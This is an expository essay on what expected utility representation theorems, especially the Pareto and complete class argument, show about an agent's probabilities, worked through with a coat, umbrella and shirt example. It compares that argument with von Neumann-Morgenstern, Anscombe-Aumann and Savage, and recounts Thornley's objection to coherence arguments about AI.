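# What an expected utility representation establishes about an agent's probabilities, and what it does not

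## The basic terms and an example used throughout

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will come of each option. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule goes back to eighteenth-century debates about the value of gambles. According to Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014), Frank Ramsey was the first to derive it from conditions on preference. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the first rigorous derivation of probabilities and utilities together.

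Derivations like these start from an agent's choices. If the choices are orderly in some precise sense, one can prove that there are probabilities and utilities such that anyone who had them and maximised expected utility would choose the same way. Such a pair is called an *expected utility representation*. One result of this kind assumes little about the agent. Roughly, it assumes that no alternative open to the agent would have served it at least as well however things turned out, and better in some case. Under some further conditions, it follows that the agent's choice maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with a weight for each way things might be. Philosophers disagree about whether these weights, which look like beliefs about what is likely, really are such beliefs.

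### Worlds, options and utility

An agent is leaving the house for the day and can wear a heavy coat, carry an umbrella or go out in a shirt. These are the *options*. It will either rain or stay dry, and these two possibilities are the *worlds* of the problem, which many authors call states. A world is one complete way things might be, as far as the decision is concerned. Each option has an outcome in each world, and *utility* is a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own standards.

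| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | 10 | 0 |
| Umbrella | 7 | 7 |
| Shirt | 0 | 10 |

The coat is perfect in the rain and stifling in dry weather, the shirt is the reverse, and the umbrella is decent either way. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so adding five to every entry or doubling them all would change nothing, but the relative sizes of the differences matter. In the rain, switching from the shirt to the umbrella adds 7 to the utility, and switching from the umbrella to the coat adds only 3.

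Two worlds are enough because nothing else affects how the three options turn out. Bradley, who also uses an umbrella example, contrasts the probability of rain with that of a dust storm on Mars, which is irrelevant to what to carry.

The agent's choice must not influence which world is the actual one. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes a man who likes to drink and must drive home from a party. He sets out his worlds as "accident" and "no accident". Drinking has a utility of −100 with an accident and 1 without, while staying sober has −101 and 0. Drinking is one point better in both worlds, but it is plainly the wrong choice because it makes an accident more probable. The weather example meets the requirement because carrying an umbrella neither causes nor prevents rain.

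### Pareto efficiency and mixed policies

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an option to each thing the agent might observe before choosing. If the agent first looks out of the window and sees either a grey or a clear sky, "coat if grey, shirt if clear" is one of nine possible policies. If there is nothing to observe, a policy is just a choice of one option.

A policy is *Pareto-efficient* when no available alternative does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. Statisticians call such a policy admissible. Economists usually apply this test, named after Vilfredo Pareto, to people rather than worlds. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies it to an agent acting on behalf of several principals, whose policy is Pareto-efficient if no other would do better for one principal without doing worse for another. Bradley, following John Broome, also treats worlds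 like people, counting people, times and states of the world as "locations" at which a benefit can fall and drawing up the same kind of table for each.

The coat, umbrella and shirt all pass the test. The coat has the highest utility in the rain, the shirt has the highest in dry weather, and the umbrella beats the shirt in the rain and the coat in dry weather. A torn umbrella with utilities of 4 and 7 would fail, because the sound umbrella has the same utility in dry weather and a higher one in the rain. The test does not determine which of the coat, umbrella and shirt to choose.

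The agent can also adopt a *mixed policy*, which chooses among options by a random device with known chances. Its utility in a given world is the average of the options' utilities there, weighted by their chances. A fair coin between coat and shirt yields (10 + 0)/2 = 5 in the rain and likewise 5 in dry weather, which is worse than the umbrella's 7 in both. A biased coin cannot match the umbrella in both worlds either. If the coat has chance *q*, the mixture yields 10*q* in the rain and 10(1 − *q*) in dry weather, and these always add up to 10, so they cannot both reach 7. By contrast, a fair coin between coat and umbrella yields 8.5 in the rain and 3.5 in dry weather, and no other policy, mixed or not, does at least as well in both worlds and better in one.

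### Expected utility

The only chances so far belong to the coin. Nobody has yet put a number on rain. Let *p* be a weight on rain, somewhere from 0 to 1, and let dry weather have the remaining 1 − *p*. To get an option's expected utility, multiply its utility in each world by that world's weight and add:

- coat: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*
- umbrella: 7*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7
- shirt: 0*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10(1 − *p*)

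The coat has the highest expected utility when *p* is above 0.7, the umbrella when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the shirt when *p* is below 0.3. The umbrella ties with the coat at 0.7 and with the shirt at 0.3.

*Weights* are non-negative numbers assigned to worlds and scaled to sum to one. The term is deliberately neutral, because the arithmetic does not require the numbers to represent anyone's degrees of belief.

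### Probability, Bayes' theorem and updating

Where numbers do stand for how confident an agent is that something is true, they are *degrees of belief*, or credences. The usual standard for them is the probability calculus. With finitely many worlds it comes down to three laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists as conditions on credences:

- Non-negativity: no world has a number below zero.
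- Total of one: the numbers on all the worlds sum to 1.
- Additivity: the number on a proposition is the sum of the numbers on the worlds in which it is true.

Someone who is 75 per cent confident of rain and 30 per cent confident of dry weather breaks the second law. The laws are mathematical. Probabilism is the further claim that a person's degrees of belief rationally ought to obey them.

Additivity has no work to do until there are more worlds, so bring the sky back in. There are now four, and suppose the agent's degrees of belief before looking out are these:

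| | Grey sky | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.4 |

By additivity the probability of rain is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and that of a grey sky is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The *conditional probability* of one proposition given another is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the second, provided that is not zero:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

So the probability of rain is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 given a grey sky and 0.2/0.6, or one third, given a clear one. An agent who cannot see the sky should take the umbrella, but one who can should wear the coat under a grey sky, where the coat's expected utility is 7.5, and carry the umbrella under a clear one. The expected utility of that policy is 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.2, slightly more than the 7 from always taking the umbrella.

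*Bayes' theorem* follows from the definition of conditional probability in a line or two of algebra:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis (rain) and E is a piece of evidence (a grey sky). The probability of a grey sky given rain is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the theorem again gives 0.6 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.75. The theorem is useful because the probabilities on the right-hand side are often easier to find out. *Conditionalization*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of medical tests. One knows how common the disease is and how often sick and healthy people test positive, and wants the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick. But all the probabilities in the formula are probabilities at the same time. In the weather example, they are all degrees of belief that the agent has before going to the window.

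*Bayesian updating* is the practice of changing one's degrees of belief over time by *conditioning* on what one learns. To do the conditioning calculation after seeing a grey sky, the agent drops the two worlds with a clear sky, which leaves 0.3 for rain and 0.1 for dry, and rescales these to sum to one, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. If she instead jumps to 0.9 for rain, or stays at 0.5, she doesn't contradict any theorem, because her new numbers can still obey all three laws and Bayes' theorem. She does break a rule about how later beliefs should relate to earlier ones, but justifying that rule takes an argument beyond algebra.

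The updating rule and the theorem are easy to confuse because both have been called "Bayes' rule". Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* points out that some authors use the name for the updating rule, while others have used it for the theorem. When people ask whether an agent must update by Bayes' rule, they mean the updating rule.

### "As if" and "because"

A *representation theorem* typically shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain constraints, then there are a probability function and a utility function whose expected utility ranking matches those preferences (Meacham and Weisberg 2011, *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*). One of the constraints is usually transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Others are more technical and vary from theorem to theorem. In the standard versions, only one probability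 function fits the preferences, and only one utility function does once its zero and unit are chosen.

The theorem about Pareto-efficient policies has a similar form, but it takes the utilities as given and its main condition is efficiency. A geometrical argument then shows that suitable weights exist, though more than one set of weights may be suitable. For an agent who takes the umbrella, for example, a weight on rain of 0.31, 0.5 or 0.69 will do.

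Now take a man who picks up his umbrella every morning out of habit. He doesn't look at the sky or listen to forecasts, and he would shrug if a neighbour asked him about the chance of rain. His choice maximises expected utility with a weight of one half on each world, so he chooses *as if* he thought rain and dry weather equally likely. His neighbour has read a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of rain. She calculates expected utilities of 5, 7 and 5 for the three options and takes her umbrella *because* of what she believes. The same representation fits them both on mornings like this one. If the forecast rises to 90 per cent, the coat is worth 9 to her and she puts it on, while he still takes the umbrella.

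Meacham and Weisberg make the point with two examples. The first is a bank machine, which can be represented as a tireless human teller. In the second, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences are the same, the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, but they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Perhaps a law of psychology, or the very concepts of belief and preference, rules out this kind of mismatch. If so, as Meacham and Weisberg reply, that law or conceptual connection is an assumption added to the theorem.

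The gap doesn't matter for some purposes. The entry *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of deliberation, whatever procedure produced them, so a rational agent can meet it without calculating anything. But the same entry takes the probabilities to express the agent's confidence in each world, and the man with the umbrella may have no such confidence. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) objects to reading the probabilities this way, because the theorems give no indication that a probability function constructed from preferences must correspond to degrees of belief.

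His case raises four questions about the weights.

- Does the agent hold them internally? A weight of one half on rain might correspond to something in the man's head, or only to a regularity in what he carries.
- Must they obey the laws of probability? Weights sum to one because theorists scale them that way. Could numbers that break the laws account for the same choices, and if the man does have degrees of belief about the weather, does anything in his choices oblige them to obey?
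- Must the agent update them by Bayes' rule? "Coat if grey, umbrella if clear" is the policy that conditioning on the sky recommends. Does an agent who follows it have to change its beliefs on seeing the sky?
- Do they match frequencies? Suppose that where the man lives it rains one day in ten. Is a weight of one half on rain then a mistake, and if so, whose?

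## How Pareto efficiency yields weights on worlds

The umbrella is Pareto-efficient, and it has the highest expected utility for any weight on rain from 0.3 to 0.7. In general, if a policy is efficient and the agent was free to mix its options, there are weights on worlds for which no alternative has a higher expected utility. We can find these weights without asking the agent what it believes.

Abraham Wald proved the first theorems of this kind in the 1940s, for statisticians who must choose a procedure for turning data into decisions without knowing the true state of affairs. A set of procedures is a *complete class* if, for every procedure outside it, some procedure inside does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. A statistician can then ignore every procedure outside the class. Roughly, a complete class theorem shows that the procedures that maximise expected utility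 for some set of weights on the worlds form a complete class.

Later textbooks and lecture notes prove the simplest case, with finitely many worlds and options, by a short geometrical argument. Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) retells this argument and recommends Peter Hoff's course notes for a fuller treatment. Wentworth's *Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022), a terse post, starts from the same result and arrives at conditional expected utility. Thomas Kwa wrote a more readable version that year, after Wentworth asked for one.

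Demski prefers this argument to the better-known Dutch book argument, in which a bookmaker offers an agent with incoherent degrees of belief a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Those bets are hypothetical, and he doubts that consistency with a thought experiment is a good reason for a real-life decision. But when an agent's policy is inefficient, a better policy is available in the decision it actually faces.

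### The separating line

Each option is a point on a graph with utility in rain on the horizontal axis and utility in dry weather on the vertical axis. The coat is (10, 0), the umbrella is (7, 7) and the shirt is (0, 10). Each world has its own axis, so the version with four worlds, where the sky is grey or clear, has four axes. In that version, the policy "coat if grey, umbrella if clear" is the point (10, 7, 0, 7), with the two rainy worlds listed first and grey before clear in each pair. The argument is the same for any finite number of axes.

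A mixed policy that chooses between two options at random lies on the straight line between their points, nearer to the option with the greater chance. Mixtures of the coat, umbrella and shirt fill the triangle between their three points. This triangle is *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Next, shade every point that improves on the umbrella. These are the points above and to the right of (7, 7), including those directly above it or directly to its right. This region is convex too. Since the umbrella is efficient, no shaded point lies in the triangle.

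When two convex sets have no point in common, one can always draw a straight line with one set on each side, though the sets may touch the line. This is the separating hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane being what replaces the line when there are more than two axes. Here the line has to pass through (7, 7), because that point belongs to the triangle and is also the corner of the shaded region. One line that works is

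x + y = 14

where x is utility in the rain and y is utility in dry weather. The coat and the shirt both have x + y = 10, so they lie below the line, and every shaded point has a sum above 14.

To read off the weights, divide the equation by the sum of the numbers in front of x and y:

½x + ½y = 7

The left-hand side is now the expected utility of a policy when rain and dry weather each have a weight of one half. Every point on the line has an expected utility of 7, and every point below it has less. The whole triangle lies on or below the line, so no available policy has a higher expected utility than the umbrella.

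Any separating line yields two non-negative weights that sum to one. Its equation has the form ax + by = c, with the improvements on the side where ax + by is larger. Neither a nor b can be negative. If a were negative, moving far enough right from (7, 7) would cross to the wrong side of the line, yet every point on that path is an improvement. And a and b cannot both be zero, since the equation would then not describe a line. Dividing each by a + b therefore gives the weights.

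The converse is easier to prove. Suppose a policy maximises expected utility for weights that are all above zero. An alternative that did at least as well in every world and better in at least one would have higher expected utility, so no such alternative exists and the policy is Pareto efficient.

### How far a choice narrows down the weights

The line through the umbrella's point can pivot. Tilt it one way and it touches the coat at a weight on rain of 0.7, where the two options tie. Tilt it the other way and it touches the shirt at 0.3. Any line in between separates the two regions just as well. Other choices leave more room or less:

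| Chosen policy | Weights on rain that support it |
|---|---|
| Coat | 0.7 to 1 |
| A mixture of coat and umbrella | exactly 0.7 |
| Umbrella | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| A mixture of umbrella and shirt | exactly 0.3 |
| Shirt | 0 to 0.3 |

The fair-coin mixture of coat and umbrella is at (8.5, 3.5), on the edge of the triangle. The only line through this point that doesn't cut into the triangle runs along that edge. With a weight of 0.7 on rain, the coat, the umbrella and the mixture all have an expected utility of 7. At 0.6 the umbrella would be better than the mixture, and at 0.8 the coat would be.

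An agent who tosses the coin need not have a more exact opinion about the weather than one who takes the umbrella. She may toss it because she has no idea whether it will rain. The figure of 0.7 comes from the utilities. Going from coat to umbrella loses 3 in the rain and gains 7 in dry weather, and these balance only when rain has 7/3 times the weight of dry weather. The weights also don't explain why she tossed a coin, since at 0.7 putting on the coat would have had the same expected utility.

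Wentworth notes that the weights might not be unique. A commenter on Demski's post objects that the weights may only rationalise an efficient choice, as they do for the man who takes his umbrella out of habit. The commenter's example is Nash bargaining, in which two parties settle on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. The outcome is efficient, so suitable weights exist, but one finds them only after the bargaining procedure has determined the outcome.

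The same thing can happen in the weather example. An agent could multiply each policy's utility in the rain by its utility in dry weather and pick the policy with the largest product. The umbrella's product is 49, the coat's and the shirt's are both 0, and no mixture reaches 49, so this agent takes the umbrella. A weight of one half on rain fits that choice, even though the agent used no weights to make it. Demski replied that he basically agreed with the criticism and would like to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory it leads to.

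### Why the agent must be able to mix

The theorem is false without mixed policies. In Demski's example there are two worlds and three options, worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). The option worth (2, 2) is Pareto efficient, because each of the others does worse in one of the worlds. But no weights on the worlds make it maximize expected utility. If *p* is the weight on the first world, the expected utility of (2, 2) is 2, that of (10, 1) is 1 + 9*p*, and that of (1, 10) is 10 − 9*p*. For (2, 2) to maximize expected utility, *p* would have to be both at most 1/9 and at least 8/9, which is impossible.

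Mixing removes the counterexample by making (2, 2) inefficient. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two options yields 5.5 on average in each world, and any coin that gives each of them a chance of at least 1/9 is enough to make (2, 2) inefficient. On the graph, the mixtures fill in the hollow between the two outlying points where (2, 2) sat. The proof requires only that the available points form a convex set, so a suitable range of smoothly varying options could replace the coin. An agent that has a few separate options and cannot randomise can be efficient without maximising expected utility for any weights.

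The coin brings known chances into an argument that was supposed to derive probabilities. It also brings in some expected utility theory, because the utility of a mixed policy in the rain is already an average weighted by chances. Demski wants to do without such assumptions, and one of them is easy to drop. In the statistical version, each world comes with probabilities for what the agent will observe there, so the thermometer might read one degree when the true temperature is zero. He replaces this world with several, including one where the temperature is zero and the reading is one, and another where both are zero. Each world then determines what the agent sees. He acknowledges that the chances in mixed policies are much more central to the argument, and he only sketches a way to remove them, by treating the results of coin tosses as further features of the world. This theorem also differs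 from von Neumann and Morgenstern's mainly in where the chances and the utilities come from.

How much the theorem rules out depends on which worlds are on the list. The torn umbrella, at (4, 7), is inefficient when rain and dry weather are the only worlds. It becomes efficient if we add a third world, in which a thief steals anything worth stealing, and the torn umbrella is worth 8 there and each of the other options 5. With weights of 0.3 on rain, 0.3 on dry weather and 0.4 on the thief, its expected utility is 6.5, against 6.2 for the sound umbrella and 5 for the coat and the shirt. One can make almost any behaviour efficient by adding enough peculiar worlds.

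### When a weight has to be zero

The separating line may be vertical or horizontal, in which case one of the worlds has a weight of zero. Such weights are *dogmatic*, because conditioning on evidence can never raise a weight of zero. The coat maximises expected utility when rain has a weight of 1 and dry weather a weight of 0, but it also does so at any other weight on rain from 0.7 upwards, so we need not choose the line that gives dry weather zero weight.

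With finitely many options, we can always choose weights that are all above zero. The mixtures then form a shape with flat sides and corners. The side next to the coat slopes away from the vertical, so we can tilt a vertical line there slightly without cutting into the shape. With more worlds, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum with all weights above zero.

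If the frontier is curved, an efficient point may maximize expected utility only when some world has a weight of zero. Suppose the available points fill a quarter disc of radius 10, with its straight sides along the axes. The point (10, 0) is efficient, since no other available point reaches 10 in the first world. The only line that touches the disc there without cutting into it is vertical, so the second world must have a weight of zero. If the weights were instead 0.99 and 0.01, (10, 0) would have an expected utility of 9.9, while a point slightly further round the curve, at about (9.9995, 0.101), would have about 9.9005.

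Demski originally claimed that the weights could always be positive, but a commenter gave a counterexample from forecasting. A forecaster reports a probability *r* that a coin will land heads and receives a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if it does and *r*² if it lands tails. Reporting zero is efficient, because it is the only report that avoids a penalty if the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who gives heads a weight *h* minimises her expected penalty by reporting *h*, so reporting zero is optimal only if *h* is zero. Demski conceded the point and edited the post. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees only that no available policy is above the line, and he had assumed that all the others were strictly below it. He suspected, correctly, that his original claim still held for finitely many options.

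The converse can also fail when a weight is zero. If dry weather has a weight of zero, a heavier coat worth 10 in the rain and −2 in dry weather has the same expected utility as the ordinary coat. Both score 10, the highest available, although the ordinary coat is equally good in the rain and better in dry weather. A second round of maximising solves the problem by selecting, among the tied policies, the one with the highest expected utility under weights that count dry weather. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that an allocation of utilities is Pareto-efficient if and only if some finite sequence of such maximisations selects it.

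### Prices and people

The weights sum to one because we divided by a + b. The division did not change the line x + y = 14, and weights of 7 and 3 rank all policies exactly as 0.7 and 0.3 do, because only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. In Wentworth's set-up, the coordinates can be amounts of different resources as well as success in different worlds. He points out that if one of the resources is money, we can set its weight to 1 instead. The other weights are then marginal prices, meaning how much money a little more of each resource is worth to the agent.

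*A fungibility theorem*, a post about agents who care about several things at once, also describes the ratio between two weights as the rate at which the agent should trade one value for another. An hour of one's time, for instance, should be worth a particular number of dollars. With weights of 0.7 on rain and 0.3 on dry weather, one unit of utility in the rain likewise trades for 7/3 units in dry weather. An agent might accept that rate because she thinks rain is likely, or because she cares more about how things go if it rains, and the line on the graph would be the same in both cases.

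Wentworth writes that when the coordinates are the same goal in different worlds, and the weights sum to one, the weights are a probability distribution "in the usual Bayesian sense". This is mathematically correct, since any non-negative numbers that sum to one form a probability distribution over finitely many worlds. But these weights differ from a list of prices only in what the axes stand for and in the choice of scale, and neither is a fact about what the agent thinks.

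The axes can also stand for people. Suppose a mother is planning an outing for her children, Ann and Ben. The zoo is worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, the beach is worth 7 to each, and the museum is worth 0 to Ann and 10 to Ben. This is the weather table with new labels. If she picks the beach, the proof yields a weight on Ann, which can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. This weight measures how much Ann's interests count in the choice and is not a probability.

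John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the classic result of this kind. As Critch and Russell present it, an agent acts for several principals who have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, and any Pareto-efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities. Demski derives a similar result by applying the separating-line argument to people instead of worlds. He calls the parallel a mathematical pun and warns that social utility and expected utility need not be the same thing just because both can be derived from Pareto efficiency. Harsanyi's theorem does not require equal weights on people, just as the complete class theorem does not single out any particular weights on worlds.

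Critch and Russell also show that fixed weights are not enough when the principals hold different beliefs. Each principal's weight must then shift as observations come in, favouring those whose beliefs predicted the observations better. Demski describes this shift as an update by Bayes' rule. Even weights that update this way need not measure anyone's confidence, because here they determine how much each principal's interests count.

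### What Kwa's version leaves open

Kwa's example is an excellent poker player who has never studied probability. When she imagines her opponent raising, she intuitively judges that he would be bluffing, and she plans to call. If her strategy is Pareto-efficient, one can model her as maximising expected utility, though Kwa adds that this holds only in a weak sense. He writes P for the function that assigns a weight to each world, and cautions that the argument shows only that P sums to one. It does not connect P with frequencies, whereas one can make that connection in von Neumann and Morgenstern's set-up, where the options are lotteries with stated probabilities.

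Taken literally, the caution is slightly too strong. The proof also shows that no weight is negative, and a given choice from given options can narrow the weights considerably. For example, a weight of 0.9 on rain cannot represent the umbrella as the best choice. These limits come from the table of utilities and the choice itself, and Kwa is right that they do not tell us what P measures. The poker player's strategy could be efficient whether her weights match how often her opponent bluffs or are far off.

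### Thornley's objection

Some writers on AI safety draw a much stronger conclusion from the complete class theorem and several others, which they call coherence theorems. They hold that any agent that does not behave like an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue *dominated strategies*, which leave it with something worse in one respect, and better in none, than it could have had. They argue that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies and would therefore behave like expected utility maximisers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems usually cited supports the first of these claims.

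The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive an expected utility representation from axioms about preference, without reference to dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences within each world are transitive and *complete*. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

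Thornley illustrates the alternative with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither to the other, and still prefer neither when a dollar comes with the egg. If she were indifferent, the dollar would make her prefer the egg. She instead has a gap in her preferences, and no single number can express how good the album is compared with the egg. For an agent with gaps like this, there are no points to plot on the graph, so the proof cannot begin.

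The usual argument against such gaps is that they make an agent exploitable. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, since she has no preference between them, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar worse off. Thornley answers that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He argues that this rule never forces her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she can foresee both the trades and her own later choices.

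In the discussion that followed, one critic replied that the writers Thornley criticised had made no real mistake, because every theorem has conditions and a plain English summary always omits some of them. The critic also offered a small theorem to show that avoiding exploitation does have consequences. It says that if an agent has a price for every switch between two situations, and no round trip ever costs it money overall, then its preferences cannot form a cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it excludes only cycles of strict preference. The complete class theorem requires a stronger kind of transitivity, which also covers indifference, and he thinks the argument for that kind presupposes completeness.

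Thornley and the critic eventually agreed about what the theorems prove, but disagreed about whether anyone had seriously misdescribed them. The critic had long held that coherence arguments alone cannot show that an AI system will have goals. Thornley is right that the complete class theorem assumes completeness and so cannot establish it.

In a simpler case, an agent with no gaps in her preferences can fail to maximise expected utility without pursuing a dominated strategy. The neighbour who reads the forecast believes that the chance of rain is 90 per cent. Given that belief, the coat has an expected utility of 9 and the shirt 1, but she goes out in the shirt. Her choice is still Pareto-efficient, because nothing else does as well if the day stays dry. The theorem therefore supplies weights on which the shirt maximises expected utility, but those weights put at most 0.3 on rain.

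## Comparison with von Neumann and Morgenstern, Anscombe and Aumann, and Savage

In the neighbour's case, the Pareto theorem used only her utilities and a single choice. Three other theorems also derive an expected utility representation, but from different information about the agent. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences among *lotteries*, which are options that yield outcomes with stated probabilities, and derived utilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) started from preferences among options with no stated probabilities and derived both probabilities and utilities. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann used lotteries with known chances to measure belief about events whose chances are not known.

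| Theorem | What it takes as given | What it derives | How far the result is unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries | Utilities | Up to the zero and unit of the scale |
| Pareto | Utilities in each world, mixing with known chances, an efficient policy | Weights on worlds | Often only a range of weights |
| Anscombe and Aumann | Preferences among bets that pay out in lotteries | Weights and utilities | One set of weights; utilities up to zero and unit |
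| Savage | Preferences among acts with no stated chances | Weights and utilities | One set of weights; utilities up to zero and unit |

### Reading a utility off an indifference

Suppose rain is certain, so that only the rain column of the weather table matters. The agent likes the coat best, then the umbrella, then the shirt. We cannot tell from this ranking whether the umbrella is nearly as good as the coat or barely better than the shirt. To find out, von Neumann and Morgenstern would offer her a choice between the umbrella and a spin of a roulette wheel that gives her the coat with chance *a* and the shirt otherwise. When *a* is close to 1 she spins the wheel, and when it is close to 0 she takes the umbrella. If she is indifferent at 0.7, the umbrella's utility is 7 on a scale with the shirt at 0 and the coat at 10.

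In von Neumann and Morgenstern's example, a man prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. He can have a cup of coffee, or a glass that will be filled with tea or milk at fifty-fifty odds. If he takes the coffee, then its utility for him is more than halfway from that of milk to that of tea.

The method works only if the agent's preferences are orderly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms come to this:

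- Completeness and transitivity: the complete class theorem assumes these within each world, and here they apply to the agent's preferences among all lotteries.
- Betweenness: if she prefers A to B, then a lottery between them is better than B and worse than A.
- Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, then swapping C for a small enough chance of A leaves her with something still worse than B, and swapping A for a small enough chance of C leaves her with something still better than B.
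- Reduction: only the final chances of the outcomes matter to her, so it makes no difference whether she gets them in one spin or two.

Later textbooks usually replace some of these axioms with the *independence* axiom. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and some third thing to the same lottery with B in A's place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list independence because their axioms apply to utilities. Two equally good prospects have the same utility, so they could substitute one for the other in any lottery without a further axiom.

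*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) also uses this kind of substitution to prove the theorem. For example, a lottery might yield the umbrella with chance 0.5, the coat with chance 0.2 and the shirt with chance 0.3. Since the agent is indifferent between the umbrella and the wheel set at 0.7, we can replace the umbrella with the wheel. The chance of the coat is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, and otherwise she gets the shirt. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to one between the best and worst outcomes, and she prefers the lottery with the greater chance of the best outcome. Multiplying that chance by 10 gives the expected utility on the scale from 0 to 10, which here is 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.5.

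Only the zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary. Squaring the utilities would keep the coat, umbrella and shirt in the same order, but the umbrella's utility would be 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the agent would have to be indifferent at a chance of 0.49 instead of 0.7.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which probability-weighted averaging is correct. Their system therefore cannot represent a taste for gambling itself as a separate quantity. They also had doubts about completeness, long before Thornley's objection. They allowed that a person might be unable to say which of two things she prefers. They thought a theory without the completeness axiom would need utilities with several dimensions, but they did not develop such a theory.

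### Where the stated probabilities come from

All of this takes the wheel's 0.7 as given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted probability as frequency in long runs, so a chance of 0.7 means that the wheel awards the coat in about 70 per cent of a long series of spins. They noted that many people think of probability as a subjective estimate, but they rejected that reading because they wanted to construct an individual's utilities from probabilities and needed a numerical basis for doing so.

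In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern added that anyone who objects to interpreting probability as frequency can axiomatise probability and preference together. They wrote that this also leads to a satisfactory numerical utility, and promised to discuss it on another occasion. Savage's theory axiomatises the two together in this way.

The frequency reading is workable. Hu (2013), in *Expected utility theory from the frequentist perspective*, translated each axiom into one about the relative frequencies that outcomes approach in the long run. Preferences that satisfy these axioms match an average of utilities weighted by those frequencies. Kwa had this connection with frequencies in mind when contrasting lotteries with the Pareto weights. But von Neumann and Morgenstern stipulated the connection, and it applies to the wheel's probabilities, so their theorem does not show that an agent's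 own opinions match any frequency.

It matters whether the agent accepts the stated chances. Suppose she suspects that the wheel is rigged and treats a stated 0.7 as 0.5. If she is indifferent between this wheel and the umbrella, we will record a utility of 7 for the umbrella when its utility to her is 5. This is a practical worry for anyone who runs experiments with people, as Davidson and Suppes had done. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956), they pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms use a numerical concept of probability without interpreting it in terms of behaviour.

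### Measuring belief with a roulette wheel

If the agent does trust the wheel, we can use it to measure her belief about rain. We offer her a choice between two tickets for the same dinner. One wins if it rains tomorrow, and the other wins with chance *q* on a spin of the wheel. Suppose she prefers the rain ticket when *q* is 0.5, prefers the wheel ticket when *q* is 0.7, and is indifferent when *q* is 0.6. Anscombe and Aumann's method then gives rain a weight of 0.6.

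The reason is simple algebra. Let *w* be the weight on rain, *u* the utility of the dinner and *v* the utility of going without. Indifference means that the two tickets have the same expected utility:

*wu* + (1 − *w*)*v* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*v*

This rearranges to (*w* − 0.6)(*u* − *v*) = 0. She wants the dinner, so *u* and *v* differ, and *w* must be 0.6 however much she wants it. Her choice of the umbrella fits any weight on rain from 0.3 to 0.7, but the tickets narrow this to a single number because we can set the wheel to any chance and see where her preference changes.

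In the full theory, every option is a bet on which world is actual, with lotteries as prizes. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* compares it to a bet on a horse race in which the winner collects a voucher for a roulette bet instead of cash. The axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, plus others that connect the worlds to one another. According to *Great Expectations. Part II*, theorists typically regard the roulette probabilities as objective, because the properties of the device determine them, and the probabilities of the worlds as subjective, because they describe the decision maker's beliefs.

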